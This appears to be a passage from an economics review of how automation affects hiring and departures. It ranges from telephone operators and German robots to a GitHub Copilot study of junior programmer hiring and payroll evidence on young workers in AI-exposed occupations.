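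They compared these workers with similar workers at firms that had a spike some years later, which avoids comparing firms that automated with firms that never would. The method, an event study, is a form of difference-in-differences that estimates the earnings gap between the two groups for each year, so it shows whether the gap opened only after the spike. Even if it did, a firm might have automated because of something else that also affected its staff, such as a new owner.

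After an automation spike, existing staff became more likely to leave and spent more days without work. Over five years they lost a total of roughly a tenth of one year's pay. Daily wages hardly changed for those in work, so the loss came from time out of a job. Unemployment and other benefits offset only part of it. Older workers and those with long service lost the most.

Payroll records of this kind don't always show why people left, so it is unclear how many of these departures a redundancy count would have caught. Some will have been dismissals and others resignations or early retirements. The departures were also more gradual than in a mass layoff and affected far fewer people. If a firm of 300 lost five more people a year than it otherwise would have, after five years it would have lost 25 extra staff, many of them older, and might never have filed a notice or made an announcement.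 The Dutch study is a counterexample to the idea that automation mainly reduces hiring, but announced job cuts could still miss many of the departures it found.

### Fewer people entering or more people leaving

Each of these cases covers one technology or one country's firms. In the United States, the number of routine jobs, such as those of machine operators and filing clerks, has been falling for decades as many kinds of automation have spread. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2020) asked in *The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs* whether this happened because more people left such jobs or fewer entered them. They used the official household survey, which interviews the same people in successive months and so records moves between jobs, unemployment and being outside the labour force.

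Most of the decline in routine work came from fewer people entering it. Unemployed people and those outside the labour force became less likely to move into routine jobs, and this drop was especially important among the young. Higher rates of leaving contributed less. An occupation with ordinary turnover needs steady recruitment to stay the same size, so a modest reduction in hiring adds up over the years.

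The fall in the number of people entering routine jobs harmed some workers. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2017), in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that the decline in these jobs was concentrated in a few groups, such as younger men with little education, and that the same groups account for much of the growth in the number of people without jobs or in low-paid service work. In their model, advances in automation alone could not reproduce both the shift between occupations and the fall in employment seen in the data. Other forces were probably at work, and an employer who blamed every missing routine job on machines would be overstating their effect.

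### What decides who bears the cost

A firm can avoid dismissals if enough people leave before the machine is ready. If a share *q* of staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, a fraction (1 − *q*)^*t* remains after *t* years. The table shows how many years it takes to reach a given cut by attrition alone.

| Posts no longer needed | 40% leave a year | 22% leave a year | 10% leave a year |
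|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 6.5 | 15.3 |

The first column is AT&T's turnover at its highest, and the second is close to the current US quit rate. These are best cases, since turnover slows once hiring stops. With two or three years' preparation, a telephone company could in principle have lost most of its surplus operators without dismissing anyone, but it had to keep every switchboard staffed until the day of the changeover, so many women were still in their jobs when the work stopped. A German car plant that added robots over two decades had far more time. A Dutch firm that concentrated its spending in one year may have had less, although the departures that followed took years.

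Growth in demand can also give a firm time to adjust. If dial removed two-thirds of the operators needed for a given number of calls, the number of calls had to triple to keep all of them busy. Over a long enough period, it more than tripled. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, puts the number of US operators at around 178,000 in 1920, about 342,000 in the middle of the century and 40,000 by 1984, though this is a different count from the census figures above. The adjustment was harsher where demand was weak. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women's employment did fall after the change to dial in the cities that the Depression hit worst. But a slump also reduces youth hiring without automation, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

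Unions and the law affect how easily employers can dismiss people. Dauth and colleagues found that robots displaced manufacturing workers mainly in areas where unions were weaker. German law also generally stops an employer from dismissing someone it could move to a vacant job in the company, which fits the pattern of workers changing tasks within their plants. This protects existing staff but does not create jobs for new entrants.

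I would not rest the whole explanation on the law, because the Netherlands spoils it.

Dutch employers generally need permission from a public agency or a court to dismiss a permanent employee who objects, yet long-serving Dutch staff were the ones who lost out. Firms may have encouraged them to leave, or their skills may no longer have fitted. Some of the difference between the German and Dutch findings may come from the research designs. Dauth and colleagues measured predicted exposure across whole counties, so plants that never bought a robot are mixed in with those that did. Bessen, Goos and colleagues looked inside firms that had just automated, where displacement should be easiest to see. Robots and custom software may also affect jobs differently.

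Whether the employer has other work to offer seems to me as important as the law. German plants could retrain a machine operator for a better job in the same building. The telephone companies needed technicians to maintain the new switches, but they gave nearly all of those jobs to men. Hotels, hospitals and large firms hired women to run their private switchboards, and the number of operators at such employers rose from 23,000 in 1930 to about 41,000 by 1940. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change to dial moved fewer than one in a hundred existing operators into those jobs.

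### Reasoning from these cases to AI

Mechanical switching took over the connecting of local calls, which was nearly all of most operators' work, and AT&T's managers could say in advance how many operators they would no longer need. AI tools do parts of many jobs, and the size of those parts changes with each new model. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that mechanical switching purely replaced labour, while AI will affect different kinds of work differently. The operators' experience is therefore a good guide to what happens when a machine takes over an entire occupation, but not to how often AI will do so.

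The speed of adoption also differs, though the effect of that difference is uncertain. Dial reached 32% of the Bell system's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. GitHub Copilot reached 62% of the large firms in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* in two and a half years. But in any one city dial arrived overnight, while a company that buys an AI licence may take years to rearrange its work around it. AT&T faced the same difficulty before it began installing dial. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the long delay partly to how closely operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did. If companies buy AI quickly but reorganise slowly, much of the adjustment can happen through attrition. The early Copilot evidence, where firms cut hiring without raising departures, fits that. If companies learn to reorganise quickly,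 the Dutch pattern becomes more likely.

A bigger worry is that people displaced by AI may not be able to move into other work as earlier workers did. Would-be operators became typists and secretaries, and young Germans who missed out on factory work found jobs in business services. Both groups moved into work that the new machines could not do. AI is aimed at office work, which absorbed many of these people. However, nobody in 1920 could have named all the new uses that employers would find for young women's labour, and firms may again find uses for people once they are easier to hire. This happened in the historical cases, but they cannot show that it will happen again when the technology keeps improving and reaches many occupations at once.

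The groups of workers were unusual too. Operators were young women at a time when many women left paid work on marriage, so turnover was high and many jobs could be cut through attrition. German manufacturing had strong unions and an apprenticeship system. An American insurer's claims department has neither, and its staff may be less willing to leave now than when jobs are plentiful.

The long rise in operator numbers also shows the risk of judging AI from totals over a few years. A third of American telephones were already on dial in 1930, yet the industry employed more operators than in 1920. As late as 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker, whom Price quotes, thought the decline in operator numbers might be nearly over, because she expected no machine in the foreseeable future to handle the calls that operators still took. The Bell system installed its first permanent fully electronic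 exchange the following year.

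## GitHub Copilot at 5,414 large firms

The telephone evidence is strong because the date a city switched to dial had little to do with young women's chances of finding other work. Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research found a similar accident of timing in how large companies buy software. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026), they used it to estimate how the coding assistant GitHub Copilot affected hiring and departures at 5,414 firms. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether a firm that adopts AI employs fewer people.

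GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs a platform where companies store their code and review changes to it. In January 2023 it began selling corporate customers Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside a programmer's editor, suggests lines or whole functions, and answers questions about the code in a chat window. All 5,414 firms already used the platform. They average 8,284 staff and 47 years in business, and together employ about 38% of America's programmers.

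GitHub's records gave the month each firm first bought a Copilot licence. Data on hiring and departures came from Revelio Labs, which assembles career histories from online profiles, mainly on LinkedIn. The data run from January 2021 to June 2025.

### Early adopters were already hiring more

Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would mix the technology's effect with differences that already existed between them. In September 2022, before the launch, firms that would later buy Copilot employed 10,754 people on average, against 4,218 at the others. The future buyers were hiring 2.8% of their headcount each month, against 2.15% elsewhere, and had increased their number of software engineers by 15.6% in a year, against 9.6%. Economists call this selection bias, because the firms that choose a technology differ from the rest in ways that also affect the outcome.

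Raymond and Dillon ran a simple comparison to show how misleading it can be. They compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with other firms, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Relative to the other firms, the buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10% while their technical headcount rose by about 7%, so AI could appear either to destroy jobs or to create them. Both results come largely from the technology boom of 2021. The buyers had hired more heavily during the boom, so their hiring had further to fall afterwards, but the people they had taken on still counted towards headcount.

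Selection may also explain why other researchers found that Copilot increased hiring. Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills* describes a study by researchers from LinkedIn and GitHub, who compared adopters with similar non-adopters among about 26,000 enterprises. Adopters were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in any given month. The researchers could match firms only on characteristics they observed, and growth plans are hard to observe. They also measured whether a firm hired anyone, and a firm can hire every month while taking on fewer people.

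### Contract dates set before Copilot existed

Programmers at a large company usually can't install a new tool on their own. Lawyers, security staff and the purchasing department have to vet it, and somebody has to bring them together. GitHub's customers could already do this at their scheduled contract reviews, which happened about once a year. Before Copilot, the share of customers adding licences for the ordinary platform rose from roughly 10% to 40% around a review.

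A firm with a review due in February 2023 could consider Copilot soon after the launch with little extra work. A firm with a review due in November had to wait or go through a separate approval process. GitHub and its customers had set both dates before the product went on sale, so the dates could not have been a response to it.

The review dates weren't quite random. GitHub's sales staff earned more commission on bigger contracts and had signed up the biggest customers early in the calendar year, and later reviews stayed close to those dates. Firms with early reviews were therefore larger, but they were similar to the rest in hiring rates, recent growth, industry and share of software engineers. When Raymond and Dillon allowed firms of different sizes and industries to follow different trends, their estimates hardly changed. Firms also didn't become more likely to buy Copilot as a review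 approached. About 4% of the firms without it bought it in each of the preceding months, and the rate jumped in the month of the review.

They then applied difference-in-differences, comparing firms already reviewed with firms still waiting. As an invented example, suppose firms with early reviews made 60 technical hires a quarter before the review and 40 a year later. Technical hiring was falling nearly everywhere, so that drop of a third is weak evidence by itself that the review had an effect. Over the same period, hiring at firms still waiting fell 28%, from 50 to 36. If the early firms' hiring had also fallen 28%, they would have made about 43 hires, so their actual 40 was 7% fewer.

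The early firms' higher starting point does not distort the comparison, because the method compares each group with its own past. In the year before the reviews, technical hiring in the two groups moved closely together, as the method requires.

### From 7% to 29%

Four quarters after a review, firms were making about 7% fewer technical hires than if they had followed the trend of firms still waiting for one.

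The 7% fall in hiring understates Copilot's effect, because most firms did not buy Copilot as a result of the review. Some already had it and others never would. By the fourth quarter after its review, a firm was 21.5 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than it would have been without the review. If the review changed hiring only by getting some firms to buy Copilot, the whole fall came from that 21.5% of firms.

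Imagine 100 firms that would each have made ten hires, or 1,000 in total. A 7% fall removes 70. If only 21.5 of the firms changed their behaviour, the 70 came out of the 215 hires that those firms would have made, which is about a third of them. Raymond and Dillon do this sum in logarithms, which are better suited to percentage changes and give a slightly smaller answer:

*effect of Copilot on hiring = effect of the review on hiring ÷ effect of the review on adoption = −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340*

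The instrumental-variables estimate, which uses the contract review as the instrument, is a change of −0.340 on the logarithmic scale, or a fall of 29%. The average firm made about 55 technical hires a quarter before the launch, so a fall of that size would leave about 39.

The 29% applies to induced adopters, meaning firms that bought Copilot when they did because a review was due. Firms that rushed to buy in January 2023 may have reacted differently.

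Dividing by a number as small as 0.215 also magnifies any error in the 7%. The 95% confidence interval for the 29% runs from 61% fewer hires to 9% more, so these data alone cannot rule out zero effect. The monthly data give a firmer result, with a statistically significant 7.6% drop in hiring twelve months after a review. Scaled the same way, that drop implies a fall of about 34% among induced adopters. The July 2026 slides for *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* put the monthly estimate at 36%, with an interval from 3% to 65%. Copilot probably did reduce technical hiring at these firms, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

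The comparison group also shrinks over time. A firm reviewed in February 2023 can be compared a year later only with firms whose first review came after February 2024. Most reviews were annual, so the firms still waiting by then were probably a minority on longer contracts and may not be typical.

### Fewer junior programmers and a higher bar for senior ones

Firms appear to have hired less because they wanted fewer people. Four quarters after a review, they had about 14% fewer technical job advertisements open, though this estimate is borderline significant. Their advertisements stayed open for about as long as before. If firms had been struggling to find people with AI skills, vacancies should have taken longer to fill.

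To see which jobs had gone, Raymond and Dillon measured how much coding each kind of technical job involved. They collected people's LinkedIn descriptions of jobs that started between 2018 and 2022, removed the job titles, and had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the share of duties that consisted of writing, testing, explaining or debugging code. Software engineers scored 47%, and design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products, scored 5%.

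Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, found that 19.2% of US LinkedIn users had edited the title or description of a job after leaving it. These edits may add noise to the coding scores, but they should be unrelated to the month in which an employer's GitHub contract came up for review.

Hiring fell for jobs that were both junior and in one of the four roles with the most coding: software engineers, application developers, data engineers and quality-assurance engineers. Among induced adopters, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, with an interval from 72% fewer to 1% more. Hiring did not detectably fall for experienced software engineers, or for systems and infrastructure engineers of any seniority. The share of junior technical recruits who started in one of the four coding-heavy roles dropped from 72% to 52%.

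An exposure score for a whole occupation would have missed most of this fall in hiring, because it would have combined a steep drop among junior software engineers with little change among senior ones. When Raymond and Dillon pooled the two groups, they found no reliable link between how much coding a role involved and how far hiring fell.

A junior programmer's work often comes in separate pieces that someone else can specify and check. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to separate from design decisions and responsibility for keeping the system running. This fits Garicano, Li and Wu's argument that AI replaces people more easily in jobs that an employer can split into separate tasks. Experienced engineers may also be using Copilot for work they once delegated to juniors. Either explanation could hold even though novices have gained the most speed from AI tools in experiments.

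Firms took on about as many experienced software engineers as before, but those recruited in the third and fourth quarters after a review had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a postgraduate degree. Recruitment from outside into experienced roles fell by about 13%, while internal moves showed no clear change. Around half of the profiles lack a degree date, so the experience figure is less reliable than the hiring figures.

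Raymond and Dillon found no sign that firms had moved the work to India, where 58% of them already had technical staff. They estimate a slightly larger slowdown in India than at headquarters, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

### Sixteen hires in a workforce of 8,284

The fall in hiring was large for the people who would have got those jobs and tiny next to the firms' total staff.

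| | Average firm after a review | Firm induced to adopt Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hires per quarter before the launch | 55 | 55 |
| Technical hires per quarter after the estimated fall | 51 | 39 |
| Missing hires per quarter | 4 | 16 |
| Missing hires as a share of 8,284 staff | 0.05% | 0.19% |

At the sample's average rates before the launch, a firm of 8,284 people would lose about 480 staff in an ordinary quarter and hire more than 600, so 16 fewer hires a quarter would be hard to notice. After a year the firm would be 64 people short, still less than 1% of its workforce. But those 64 would have joined the technical staff, which averages only 823 people, so the shortfall there would be nearly 8%. A head of engineering could notice that even if the chief executive did not.

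With 5,414 firms, Raymond and Dillon could not detect the shortfall in headcount either. A year after a review, technical headcount was 1.6% lower, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Their hiring estimate predicts a drop of about that size. The average firm hired 17.7 technical workers a month, so a 7.6% fall means 1.35 fewer hires each month and 16 fewer over the year, or 2% of a technical headcount of 823. They calculate that hiring would have to stay at the lower rate for about two years before the gap in headcount reached 3.5%, roughly the size their data could detect.

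The study found no clear change in separations, but some increase is quite possible. Twelve months after a review, departures of technical staff were 2.9% higher, well within the margin of error, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Those figures are averages over all reviewed firms, most of which had not changed their behaviour. For induced adopters, the quarterly data give an estimated 17% rise in departures, with an interval from 28% fewer to 89% more.

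Online profiles also show that somebody left but not why, so a fall in resignations could hide a rise in redundancies, or the reverse. The data are consistent with firms having adjusted without any redundancies, in which case a redundancy count would have shown no effect, but they cannot show that nobody lost a job because of Copilot.

### Looking for effects where there should be none

The method assumes that a contract review affects hiring only through Copilot, but a review might coincide with something else, such as an annual budget or a hiring freeze. Raymond and Dillon checked for this with placebo tests, which look for an effect where Copilot could not have caused one.

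The researchers first pretended that each firm's review had happened a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, and found no significant change in hiring. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test follows firms for just two quarters after the pretended review, and most of the real effect appeared in the third and fourth. After two quarters, hiring was about 3% lower following the pretended reviews and about 5% lower following the real ones. The margins of error are wide enough that the two effects could easily be the same size.

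The test on accountants is more convincing. Nearly all the firms employ accountants, and a company-wide hiring freeze or a purchase of general office AI tools should have affected them too. Four quarters after a review, hiring of accountants was 3.5% higher, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change. According to the July slides for *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, hiring of financial and investment analysts did not change either. A cut to the technology budget alone could have spared both groups, but it should also have reduced hiring of junior systems and infrastructure engineers, which did not fall.

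### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 hires a quarter to 39.2. These figures show the raw fall across the firms in the sample, whatever its cause, including firms that never bought Copilot. They happen to match the estimated effect on induced adopters, which is a different measure.

Much of the fall had other causes. Technical hiring began to drop in March 2022, when US interest rates started to rise and ten months before Copilot went on sale to enterprises. At firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimated Copilot's share of the fall under three assumptions.

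| Assumption | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm is affected only as much as the average reviewed firm | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot affects only the adopters whom a review induced to buy | 3 | 19% |
| Copilot affects every adopter as much as the induced ones | 8.1 | 51% |

They conclude that an industry-wide contraction in technical work accounts for at least half of the drop. Besides interest rates and pandemic over-hiring, they name a change in how the US taxes software research as a possible cause. Half is a reasonable working figure but not a strict minimum, because in the last row Copilot accounts for slightly more than half of the drop. Copilot's share would be higher still if the earliest buyers cut hiring by more than the induced adopters did.

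In any study that compares programmers with people in other occupations, a slump in technical hiring unrelated to AI can look like an effect of AI. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, found that growth in coders' employment slowed sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and that slower growth in the industries that employ them did not explain it. They infer a shock specific to the occupation, which could be AI, higher interest rates or the tax change. Employers face the same difficulty, and a technology director who blamed Copilot for every missing recruit since 2022 would probably have overstated its effect at least twofold.

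### Large firms, an older tool and a Microsoft co-author

Microsoft sells Copilot, employs Dillon and funded part of Raymond's work through a fellowship. The licensing records belong to GitHub, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the analysis. Microsoft would gain good publicity from a finding that Copilot spares existing staff, but not from a finding that it shuts out graduates, so its commercial interest could bias the results in either direction. The wide confidence intervals, which Raymond and Dillon publish in full, are a bigger reason for caution.

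The sample includes only private firms with headquarters in the Americas or Europe, most of them large. A small software company might respond to cheaper programming by taking on more projects and more programmers. The study doesn't track the people these firms didn't hire. Some may have found jobs as systems engineers, or as programmers at smaller companies, which would make the loss to the whole economy smaller than the loss at these firms. If the adopters won business from competitors, who then cut their own staff, the loss to the economy could be larger. The study also doesn't cover wages.

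The study also cannot separate Copilot's actual effects from the effects managers expected, so firms may have cut some hiring in anticipation.

Most of the estimates cover the first year after reviews in 2023, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. Coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks with little supervision, came later. The enterprise version of Anthropic's Claude Code was released in August 2025, after the data end. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers and estimated that those who adopted command-line agents merged 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. More capable tools may have deepened the fall in junior hiring or spread it to experienced engineers.

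The first evidence on agents and employment shows no clear effect. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms to March 2026 and compared earlier adopters of coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, programmers produced 20% to 30% more code, depending on the measure, but the firms did not complete significantly more projects because colleagues took longer to review the code. Employment did not change significantly either. The comparison is based on when firms actually adopted the tools, so selection bias is a greater risk than with contract dates. Chen and Stratton also measured headcount, where a fall in hiring takes a long time to appear. Their data rule out a drop in total staff of more than 2.9%, but an average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample, making 16 fewer hires a quarter, would take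 nearly four years to shrink by that much.

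## Young workers in US payroll records

The Copilot study is strong evidence about programmers at large firms that already used GitHub. To find out whether employers are also hiring fewer young people in other occupations, economists have used payroll files, government employment records, household surveys and online career profiles. These sources cover millions of workers but rarely show whether an employer uses AI, so most researchers rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compare employment at the top and bottom of the ranking.

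### Possible tasks and observed use

Most rankings start from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. Eloundou and colleagues scored each task by whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could halve the time it takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would also need software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

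A task can score 1 even if nobody uses AI for it. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give the example of authorising drug refills, which scores 1 although they have never observed Claude doing it. In 2026 they proposed a stricter measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if it is possible according to Eloundou's scores and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task gets full weight where Claude does all of it and half weight where Claude assists a person. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

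An invented claims handler's job shows how far apart the two scores can be.

| Task | Share of time | Possible score | How Claude's users do it | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claim details | 20% | 1 | Automated | 1 |
| Writing letters | 20% | 1 | Assisted | 0.5 |
| Searching policy records | 30% | 0.5 | Little or no use | 0 |
| Phoning customers | 30% | 0 | Little or no use | 0 |
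| Whole job | 100% | 0.55 | | 0.30 |

A score of 0.5 in the possible column means that the task needs extra software, while the same score in the observed column means that a person still does the task with help.

Real occupations can show a wider gap between possible and observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory put possible exposure in computing and mathematical occupations at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed score, 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Observed exposure is the better guide to what AI does at work now, but it reflects how one company's customers use one family of models, so it may be too low for occupations that mostly use a rival's chatbot.

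### A 19% gap at ADP's clients

Much of the argument began with a result from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms employing more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by possible exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age.

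Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (89 compared with 110 for every 100 young workers at the start). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

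The headline figure was 13% in the first version, published in August 2025, then 16% in a later version, and is now 19%. These figures exaggerate how fast the gap has grown, because the method changed. The first two came from regressions that allowed for shocks to individual firms, while the 19% is a plain comparison of employment. On the plain comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

The firm-level regressions have since become less convincing. They compare occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of the whole firm having a bad year. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match jobs to exposure scores and added newer data, the estimated fall for the most exposed group shrank from about 11% to 5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the next most exposed group, it rose slightly, from 10% to 12%. The plain comparison gives steadier estimates,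 but it cannot distinguish a firm that stopped recruiting juniors because of AI from one that was shrinking anyway and happened to employ many of them.

Total employment shows almost none of this, because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the staff. Total employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. An ADP client could have checked its headcount every month without noticing a problem.

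A redundancy count would have missed the gap too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever someone appeared on a firm's payroll who had not been there the month before, and a separation whenever someone disappeared from it. Since 2022 young workers' separation rates have fallen in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed. The gap appeared in hiring rates. Base pay hardly diverged, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in the most exposed occupations. Hyman and colleagues (2026), whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, did find suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

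How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to separate occupations where people hand tasks over to AI (automated use) from those where they ask it for help (assisted use). For each standard deviation increase in automated use, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Assisted use had no clear association with young people's employment, but was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

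The size of the gap may be peculiar to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. In the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, young people's employment grew only 2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points less at ADP's clients. The true difference in the survey could be zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar in the two sources, at 21 and 23 points. In education, health and public administration, the survey shows young people's employment growing 25 points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, while at ADP's clients it grew 7 points less. Changes to the survey's population weights explain part of that difference. For now, the ADP figure is a fair guide for banks and consultancies but a poor one for hospitals and government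 departments.

### Firms that advertised for AI integrators

Exposure scores cannot show whether the firms that hired fewer juniors are the ones using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified adopters from job advertisements. They searched 198.8 million US postings and found 603,152 that contained a term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that sought somebody to build generative AI into a firm's work, a role they call GenAI integrator. They counted any firm that had posted one of these advertisements as an adopter. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up less than 4% of the 281,111 firms but had 16% of the jobs.

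Hosseini and Lichtinger checked what employees wrote about their own jobs on LinkedIn, because posting an advertisement does not prove that a firm uses AI. The share of job descriptions mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. The trend in senior employment did not change. Juniors at adopters became less likely to leave, relative to juniors elsewhere, but hiring fell by much more than departures did. Someone counting only departures would have concluded that junior jobs at these firms were becoming more secure, as in the German factories.

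Firms choose whether to advertise for an integrator, so selection bias is a serious risk. Adopters have five times as many staff on average, and more than half are in information or professional services, which had their own boom and slump. Hosseini and Lichtinger had no equivalent of GitHub's contract dates, so they allowed junior and senior jobs in each industry to follow separate trends, and the result held. They also found no sign that interest rate surprises affect junior employment differently at adopters than at other firms.

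The timing is still odd, because junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, which is very early for firms to have reorganised their work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, and add that the decline may be temporary if those expectations were too high. They cannot test this with their data. They may also have underestimated the effect, because their comparison group includes firms whose staff use AI but which posted no such advertisement.

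### Government records and household surveys

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau builds from administrative records matching workers to employers. These records don't show occupations, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12.4% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Hires fell immediately, including backfill hires. The records extend far beyond ADP's clients, so the payroll result is less likely to be a quirk of one company's customers. But the exposure measure is less precise, because it treats a receptionist and a programmer at the same software company as equally exposed.

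Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Each month, about 2% of 22- to 25-year-olds start a job in an occupation with no observed exposure to AI, and that rate has held steady. Their rate of starting jobs in the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% lower than in 2022, a fall that is only just statistically significant. The rate did not fall in this way for workers over 25.

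Unemployment did not rise to match. Among workers of all ages, the rate in the most exposed quarter of occupations hardly changed relative to the rate for unexposed workers, and Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. The rate for young workers in exposed occupations stayed flat. Hiring could still have fallen, because unemployment rates by occupation leave out new entrants. People who were not hired may also have stayed in their old jobs, taken other work or gone back to college.

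With more recent data from the same survey, Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found almost no gap before mid-2025. From July 2025 to September 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was about 12% lower than expected from the trends for older workers and other occupations. The gap arose because young people's employment grew in other occupations and older workers' employment grew in exposed ones, while the number of young people in exposed occupations barely changed. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, the gap shrank to 2%, which could easily be due to chance.

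### How hires and departures can seem to disagree

Some researchers attribute young workers' employment losses to reduced hiring, while others find a large role for departures. Meng and Chen show that both groups can be right about the same data, because the Quarterly Workforce Indicators count hires and departures in two ways. The broad count includes everyone who was hired or left during a quarter. The narrow count includes only recruits who were still employed at the end of the quarter and leavers who had been there at the start. Someone who starts in week two and leaves in week eight adds one hire and one departure to the broad count and nothing to the narrow count, but both counts give the same change in staff numbers.

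In an invented firm with 100 young staff, the difference looks like this.

| | Ordinary quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Young staff at start | 100 | 100 |
| Recruits still there at quarter end | 12 | 8 |
| Recruits who left before quarter end | 3 | 7 |
| Existing staff who left | 12 | 12 |
| Young staff at end | 100 | 96 |
| All hires | 15 | 15 |
| All departures | 15 | 19 |

The same four missing people appear as extra departures in the broad count, which shows steady hiring, and as fewer recruits in the narrow count, which shows steady departures among existing staff.

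In the real data, Meng and Chen found that departures accounted for about four-fifths of young workers' relative loss under the broad count, while hiring accounted for more than three-fifths of it under the narrow count. They do not conclude from this difference that employers now give young people shorter jobs, because it could be chance, and because a change in when recruits start within the quarter would produce it without any job getting shorter.

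Numbers and rates can also conflict. Meng and Chen reconstructed Tucker's figures for young workers and found that the number of hires in exposed industries was down about 18% relative to other industries. Hires per existing worker were down only 6%, because there were fewer existing workers. The number of departures was down 15%, and the departure rate was down 1%. This is why Tucker could report that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 while employment stayed low. An employer whose junior hiring rate looks healthy may still be hiring fewer juniors if its junior workforce has shrunk.

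### Interest rates and the wider hiring slump

Timing is the strongest reason to doubt that AI started the decline. SIEPR cites two studies that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates started rising but before ChatGPT appeared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive but barely exposed. When they adjusted for this, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed young workers stayed at 18 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and fell. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss what higher rates did to office work. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of young workers'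 relative decline to mid-2025. Meng and Chen tried another measure of rate sensitivity and found it too weak to rule out interest rates as an explanation.

According to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026), a February 2026 note by Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed that the fall in young workers' employment became statistically detectable only in 2024, once they allowed for shocks to each firm. SIEPR's researchers infer that something other than AI probably drove the losses around 2022. They find AI a more plausible cause from 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them.

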